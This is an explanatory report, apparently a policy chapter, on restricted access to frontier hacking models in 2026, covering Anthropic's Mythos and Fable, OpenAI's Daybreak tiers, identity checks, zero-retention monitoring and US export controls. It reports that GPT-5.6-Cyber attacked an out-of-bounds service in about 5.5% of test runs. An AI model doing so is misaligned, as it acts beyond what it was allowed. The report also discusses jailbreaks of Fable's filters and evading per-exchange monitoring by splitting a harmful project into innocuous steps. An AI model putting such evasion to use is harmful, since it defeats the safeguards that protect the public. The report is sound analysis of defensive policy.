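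If Bloomberg's account is right, a short list of partners is a poor guide to how many people can reach a model. The outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers, which was not among the launch participants, rather than through a partner such as Apple or JPMorganChase. Every organisation with access also has employees and contractors, any of whom may share a login or lose one. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's filters were meant to detect hacking, so they may not have flagged people who used the model for other things.

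The case was less damaging than the LLaMA leak of 2023. Nobody is reported to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still close the route the group had used. But two weeks would have been long enough for a criminal to build exploits, because Mythos Preview had produced some overnight.

### Arguments about the decision

Supporters argued that software makers needed time. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but thought the caution was justified here. To check one of Anthropic's claims, he traced the OpenBSD repair through public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who had recently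 noticed that AI-written reports of flaws, once mostly worthless, were now often good.

Those reports predate the announcement, so many of them probably came from models that anyone could use. This supports Willison's view that the danger was real, but it also means that withholding Mythos Preview could not stop outsiders from using AI to find flaws. Anthropic agreed that public models were already good at finding flaws, and advised defenders who lacked access to Mythos Preview to start using them. The restriction mainly delayed access to AI that could turn flaws into exploits.

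The most common objection was that Anthropic had overstated the danger. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos Preview scored above 85% on one set of AISI's isolated hacking exercises, broadly comparable to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But those exercises were fairly easy, and several strong models already scored well on them. The gap between models was clearer in the 32-step attack, where one mistake can end the attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some early comparisons also caused confusion because they used an internal Anthropic version of the model that was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while Glasswing partners had a much stronger one.

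Even so, Anthropic's lead soon shrank. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which matches Mythos Preview's result in April. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous but strengthens the argument for fixing software quickly.

The security firm VulnCheck questioned whether the flaws were as serious as Anthropic claimed, since Claude had rated their severity itself. It described one batch of findings that contained three false positives, one bug that was not a security flaw and one confirmed flaw. Anthropic answered in April that human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. A larger review supported VulnCheck's doubts about severity. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source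 software that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that about 91% were real but only 62% deserved such a high rating.

In *Mythos or mirage*, an article for Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) warned companies to look past the marketing to the operational burdens the model would bring. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the attention, but it also gave up sales by not offering its strongest model to the public. Much of the evidence that the model was unusual came from AISI, which had been running the same kinds of tests on other companies' models since 2023.

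A second complaint was that a private company was deciding whom to protect. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, supported withholding the model, because releasing it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers exploits for almost all software. But he noted that if "we" were to decide when more people could have it, it mattered a great deal who "we" were. The participants also had commercial ties to Anthropic and to each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided the cloud services that partners could use to reach the model, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were not on the list.

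Anthropic replied that no single organisation could do the work alone, and that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be the right place for it. The company was already discussing the model with US officials, and in May it said it would work with the US and allied governments to add partners. The law firm Stephenson Harwood observed that governments also wanted independent verification of Anthropic's claims. AISI's tests provided some verification of what the model could do, but they gave nobody outside Anthropic a say in who received it.

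Critics also said the scheme left out small software maintainers. Much of the world's software depends on open-source code that a few people maintain, often without pay. Anthropic let them apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, and funded organisations that support them. But its flaw reports also gave them more work. Several told the company they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could write patches. By June maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Help with fixing flaws may be worth more to these maintainers than access to a model that finds more of them.

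Other countries had a similar complaint, since all 12 launch participants have their headquarters in the United States. People everywhere benefit when Windows, Linux and iPhones get patches, but those patches don't fix software written for local use. A bank in Nairobi would get the Linux patch, but nobody with Mythos Preview would examine the bank's own payment system. The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to expand access much further. But Anthropic had argued in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which suggests that it would not invite organisations in rival countries.

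Anthropic conceded that the scheme was far too small. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations then had access to Mythos Preview or were completing the checks for it.

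## February to November 2026: verified users and graded safeguards

OpenAI tried to reach that larger group by letting defenders apply for access. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who passed an automatic identity check got fewer refusals on security work, and a few organisations got more permissive models. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised to grant access by "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

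By November OpenAI was choosing which of its approved customers could use its strongest hacking model, while Anthropic, which had started with a short list of partners, was taking applications. The two schemes had become similar as OpenAI narrowed access and Anthropic widened it, probably because the models had become more dangerous and more defenders needed them.

### An applicant's route through OpenAI's programme

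OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak, with two relaxed tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Independent researchers can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a ChatGPT plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. OpenAI says they must also register two sign-in methods before the identity check begins. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy. A passkey stored on a phone does not count.

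She then sends a photo of her government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update. Persona's approval may not be enough. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, one applicant reported passing the identity check and then being told that the account might be ineligible. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule such a decision or give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the checks harder to cheat, but leaving honest applicants unable to tell what went wrong fits poorly with the promise of clear criteria.

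Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. OpenAI weighs this evidence, the risk and the applicant's ability to improve other people's security. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

The applicant also accepts the legal terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. The customer may use the models only for authorised defensive work, is responsible for everything done with its credentials, and must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Extra terms for government users forbid offensive operations, which Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed.

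After approval, an administrator turns on the relaxed mode for chosen staff or projects. Customers may not put it into products that outsiders use, because those outsiders would get access without being vetted. Security firms that want to use the restricted models for clients need to join a separate partner scheme, in which OpenAI attaches safeguards to each engagement.

Approved users can still get refusals, and OpenAI's systems may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. An individual can lose access by disabling the required account security or dropping the paid plan. If account security lapses, the user has to repeat the identity check, and reapplying does not guarantee approval.

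OpenAI has also withdrawn Daybreak Blue from some individuals after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not state in its notice how many accounts were affected or what the error had allowed.

### From fewer refusals to stronger models

The first restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. It could analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malicious software. OpenAI offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers in April. US government agencies could not yet use it, according to Axios, although OpenAI gave it to CAISI and AISI for testing.

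Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Willison (2026) was sceptical in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* because people who wanted the best tools still had to fill in an extra application form. This did not seem very different to him from Project Glasswing.

In May OpenAI described three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the levels with a React flaw that had been public since December 2025. React is a widely used toolkit for building websites.

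A user asks for an exploit to check that a repair works. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and instead offers a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but the third option, GPT-5.5-Cyber, writes the attack and takes control of a test server. Nothing in the printed request proves that the user owns the address, and at this level OpenAI relies mostly on checks it has made outside the conversation.

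GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. In June, OpenAI updated it to be more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders were still complaining in August that the leading models often refused their requests.

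That month OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for the Red tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests in an internal test, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
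| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue turned off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model completed almost none of the extra requests this let through because it was still trained to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a different version to get past these refusals. Blue is more useful than its 2.0% test result suggests, because the test left out ordinary defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches.

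One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security team might use such a program to test its staff's laptops, but a thief could use the same code to take over someone's online accounts, though Daybreak's terms forbid credential theft.

The more permissive model was not always the more capable one. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits for known flaws in ExploitGym, a set of controlled environments. It did worse in a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on ExploitBench when OpenAI used the standard limit on the number of steps. A defender might therefore reasonably choose a version of the general model with fewer safeguards over the specialised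 model.

OpenAI delayed its next general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, in August after finding very strong hacking abilities in safety tests. It released the model in September with tight limits on hacking. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk than from the general public.

Daybreak Blue relaxes Astra's safeguards only for users whose organisation also has Red approval, according to OpenAI. An independent researcher with Blue can therefore use Astra only with its standard safeguards, but can use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with relaxed ones. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI removed the exception for organisations and requires Red for relaxed safeguards. OpenAI has said it is working to bring relaxed access on Astra to Blue.

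Some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. How serious the disadvantage is depends on how close those open models are to Astra in capability.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. It was the first model in the Cyber line to be clearly more capable as well as less likely to refuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and outperformed Astra on most hacking tasks, including ones that Astra did not refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that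 GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, another OpenAI test, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had about 20, and it shows the difference in refusals more reliably than it measures skill.

OpenAI also used the model to find 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Of those, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The article warns that there had been little independent verification. Mozilla's severity ratings provide some verification of the Firefox findings, but none of the benchmark scores.

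OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking risk, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide on safeguards for dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated "High", one level lower. At launch, only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, and they needed separate approval, though OpenAI planned to open it to all Red customers later. In August, OpenAI had said that individuals could get Red too. By late November they could no longer apply, though a few had access as an exception.

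### Fable and Mythos

OpenAI's Cyber models have different weights from its public models, so they can lack refusals that OpenAI trained into the public ones. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos have the same weights as each other, so since the release of version 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has set different levels of access mostly through the filters around them.

Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that show some of the effect.

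| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | No separate score | 45.5% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | No separate score | 87.2% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | Not given | 76.3% | 67.6% without safeguards |
| Finding known flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | Not given | 89.6% | 81.3% without safeguards |
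| Designing proteins that bind to a target | Not given | 85.1% | 82.6% without safeguards |

Anthropic gives separate Mythos scores only where Fable's safeguards interfere. The safeguards evidently make no important difference to programming or computer use, and they lower the scientific research score by 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic gives no Fable score for hacking or protein design, so the table doesn't show how much capability the public loses in those areas. Anthropic's low estimate of Fable 5.1's hacking ability suggests that the loss is large.

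Programming and hacking use many of the same skills. The public gets all of Fable 5.2's programming ability, and filters are the main barrier to using the model to attack software. Anyone who found a reliable way past the filters would have something close to Mythos.

Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic sells to the public, did better without its safeguards than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three hacking and protein tests. On CyScenarioBench, it scored 67.6% to Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. An ordinary product can overtake a restricted one within months, so a developer that wants to control hacking ability has to limit its ordinary products too. Anthropic also lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but each company's score comes from different tasks, so it can't be fairly compared with Mythos's.

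Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and future models. Anthropic has steadily moved from inviting partners to accepting applications, apart from an interruption over US export controls. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

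Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Some would want access for the kind of work in the protein-design test, designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target. This is a common step in developing a drug, and Anthropic treats the restricted model as important for it.

OpenAI announced a scheme for biology before it had one for hacking. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it set up a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which offered vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version for approved work only. In September 2026, Google restricted access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, and Gemini 4 Argon, its new general-purpose flagship.

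### OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes compared

The main features of the two companies' schemes at the end of November were as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Blue: adults with a paid plan, organisations and governments. Red: approved organisations. GPT-6 Cyber: selected Red customers | Security teams, government red teams and, at the lowest relaxed tier, individuals. Life scientists have their own programme |
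| What is checked | Individuals: identity document and security key. Organisations: capabilities and planned work. GPT-6 Cyber: network address as well | Individuals: identity document. Highest security tier: review in collaboration with the US government |
| What is unlocked | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on newer ones, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced hacking abilities on Mythos, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, or advanced biology abilities on Mythos |
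| What is logged | Prompts and answers, unless the customer has zero data retention | Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, with an exception for some security customers |
| What remains forbidden | Unauthorised access, credential theft, denial-of-service attacks, resale of access | Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, at every security tier |

The companies differ most in how they treat individuals. Both accept some individuals, but independent researchers cannot apply for OpenAI's specialised models or Anthropic's highest tier. Both companies therefore end up favouring organisations, as *Asymmetry by Design* recommended and critics of vetting had feared.

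### What an identity check can establish

Passing these checks shows that an applicant is a real person or organisation with a plausible reason for using the model, but not what the applicant will do next. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have passed any such check.

OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but says they reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. Identity checks also help when something goes wrong, because OpenAI knows whom to remove, and that person will find it harder to return under a new email address. A professional with a career to lose has much more reason to be careful than an intelligence officer using someone else's identity.

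A developer also has trouble verifying that a customer is authorised to attack a particular system. It can ask for a description of the work, but it isn't party to the contract between, for example, a bank and the person testing its computers. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI monitors whether the model's actions fit the user's authorisation. This can catch a model or user exceeding the stated limits, but it is less effective if the user lied about those limits.

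Attackers who cannot pass the checks can try to take over a verified user's account. OpenAI's requirement for physical security keys makes this much harder for individual accounts, since a fake login page cannot steal the secret inside the key. If a user loses every key and password, OpenAI's support staff cannot restore the account, so an impostor cannot persuade them to do so. Using a recovery code triggers a 48-hour wait, which gives the real owner some time to notice the attempt.

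Organisations have a different weak point because their software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and that programmers sometimes accidentally leave in published code. An employee's physical key does not protect the API key. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. This would block an outsider with a stolen API key, but an intruder already inside the customer's network, or a dishonest employee, could still get through.

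Misuse may occur even when the user is honest. OpenAI tested whether its models, while working on an authorised target, would also attack a service that was out of bounds. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of the graded runs (about one in 18) and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did so. This is a large improvement in a test that OpenAI designed, but every Red customer can still use GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI recommends running such models in isolated environments and reviewing their actions, but a careless customer may do neither.

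Too few figures are public to measure how well the checks work. OpenAI said in November that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, which matches the target it set for individuals in April. Its application and help pages don't list the number of applicants, rejections or revocations. Even a revocation count would be hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that few users misbehave or that OpenAI catches few of those who do. The number of people removed after the verification error would be more informative because it would show how often the process had gone wrong.

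### Monitoring when the developer keeps no data

If identity doesn't reveal intent, the developer has to judge intent from how people use the model. That conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and security firms often want this because their prompts contain secrets. A security firm's prompts might describe an unpatched flaw, so a developer's log of them would be worth stealing.

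When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that customers might not be able to use the model with zero data retention. It was especially concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it sees less of who is using the model and why. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further and required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days.

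OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the weakness in automatic checks on which the case for keeping data is based. If a system checks each exchange separately and keeps no record of it, a user can divide a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. One request might ask how a company's login page works, the next for help with an error in some code, and a third for a way to make that code run unnoticed. The pattern is clear only to someone who sees all three. Attackers can also hide the pattern by spreading their work over several accounts.

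OpenAI's answer is a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's computers, or is encrypted on OpenAI's with a key the customer holds. Automated systems examine related exchanges together, and if they find a possible problem, OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which its staff use to decide whether to act. The customer gets a fuller alert and can share the content to appeal. OpenAI previewed the system in August, and customers who want GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set it up first.

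Anthropic plans a similar system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would automatically monitor prompts and answers stored on the customer's side. Until it is ready, Anthropic has relaxed its logging rule for Mythos 5.2, its most capable hacking model, by letting eligible Cyber Verification Program customers keep zero data retention if they already had it.

Both systems should help when an outsider takes over an account or one employee goes rogue, because the customer has the evidence and will want to investigate. They are weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. OpenAI would then have an alert it could not check, because only the customer could show it the prompts, and the customer would have strong reasons not to. OpenAI could still cut the customer off based on the alert, but if the alert was wrong, a legitimate defender would lose access and have to hand over confidential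 prompts to prove the mistake.

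## June to December 2026: the US government and the choice of who else gets access

Until June 2026, developers drew up their own lists of trusted customers, although Anthropic had promised to work with governments on adding partners. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to choose their earliest users jointly with the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

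### Executive Order 14409

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending American computer networks, including through a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 deals with access to new models.

A developer finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the NSA then consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and decides whether the model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government choose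 those partners together.

Developers can decline at every step, and section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. But that clause limits only section 3. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The voluntary version was weaker than earlier drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that in May Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days.

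The order gives the partners' purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing them. It also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the developer and the government, and no limit on how long partners may have a model before the public does. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, an organisation left off the list cannot sue under it.

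In the same order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Developers' own criteria tend to leave these defenders out. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how agencies will pay for the extra tools and services.

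The research service also warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about several companies' models, which would make those systems attractive to spies.

The reviewers also have their own uses for the models. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and it kept EternalBlue secret for years. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but leaves the later framework to set out what those limits are.

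### The directive of 12 June

Officials had until 1 August to design that framework. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, or giving any foreign national access to them. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but exempted lawful permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign.

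Anthropic could block users by country, but a user's location does not reveal their nationality. A French engineer on a work visa in Boston connects from the same network as her American colleagues. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. It therefore disabled both models for all customers, but its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

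Business customers had a similar problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many people use a model without logging in to it, because their employer has built it into a sales system or a programming tool. Some of those tools automatically switch to the newest model. To obey a nationality rule, a company would have to find every such connection and work out which staff and contractors could reach the model through it.

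Officials publicly discussed a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards, but Lutnick gave a different reason in the letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The disputed jailbreak

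Three days after the letter, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compared the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

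Anthropic responded on the evening of the letter with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

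Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find one eventually. But it argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so requiring a recall whenever one is found would stop nearly all new releases.

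Officials had some reason to worry about any weakness in Fable's filters, the main barrier between the public and Mythos's abilities. But if Anthropic described the demonstration correctly, the demonstration fell well short of removing that barrier. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Gizmodo had reported in the week of Fable's launch that the White House was curbing the centre's role.

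Restricting access by nationality was also a poor remedy for the jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal, and the letter would have let him keep his access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. A hole in Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which vetted customers already used with many of those safeguards relaxed. Fear of foreign military intelligence better explains a nationality rule, but it would hardly require excluding a Canadian hospital.

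Some observers suspected that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that his department had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models of similar ability. Rozenshtein mentioned a vendetta as a possible explanation but did not endorse it. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against that explanation, although OpenAI got much gentler treatment.

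### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export law covers information as well as goods. If an American company emails controlled designs to a factory in Germany, it has exported them. If it shows the designs to a German engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Germany, because she could take the knowledge home. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export".

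BIS normally controls items by publishing a list. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Kessler, the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

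How far the power reaches depends on what the government is trying to control, as Rozenshtein explains.

| What is controlled | Who is affected | Fit with export law before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain answers, such as exploit code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
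| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

Lutnick's letter targeted the third of these, any use at all. A foreign customer who sends Fable a prompt receives text, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

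The government could answer that a hosted model differs from ordinary software because foreign laboratories can use distillation to take some of the technology out of the country. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese developers doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a hosted model a deemed export.

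Commerce relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but says there is no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

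Another objection is based on free expression. The export regulations exempt published software, and the law on economic sanctions protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Both exemptions reflect the constitutional freedom to exchange information. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials too. Commerce had not used the sanctions law, so that protection does not directly defeat the letter. But the argument raises the question of whether the government may stop people from reading a machine's answers because some are dangerous.

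Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal framework, which it had lacked when it tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The case for controlling weights was reasonably sound, but a weights rule would not have affected ordinary customers, and it would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce dropped the controls a week after the lawsuit began, which gave the courts much less reason to settle the remaining legal questions.

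### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Foreign employees of other organisations still could not use the model. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

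According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what this involved. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the concern was about unknown users, since Commerce could check a short list of companies but not the public.

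Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

Anthropic had never opposed government vetting in principle. Earlier in June, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, as long as there were protections against political favouritism. But Anthropic said the directive lacked the transparent, fair and technically grounded process it wanted. Members of Congress also asked for an explanation. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office,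 told Lutnick that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner list

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when Mythos 5 returned. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government asked it to start with vetted partners only (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group whose participation it had "shared with the government". The company called this a short-term step while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process for future releases. It released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

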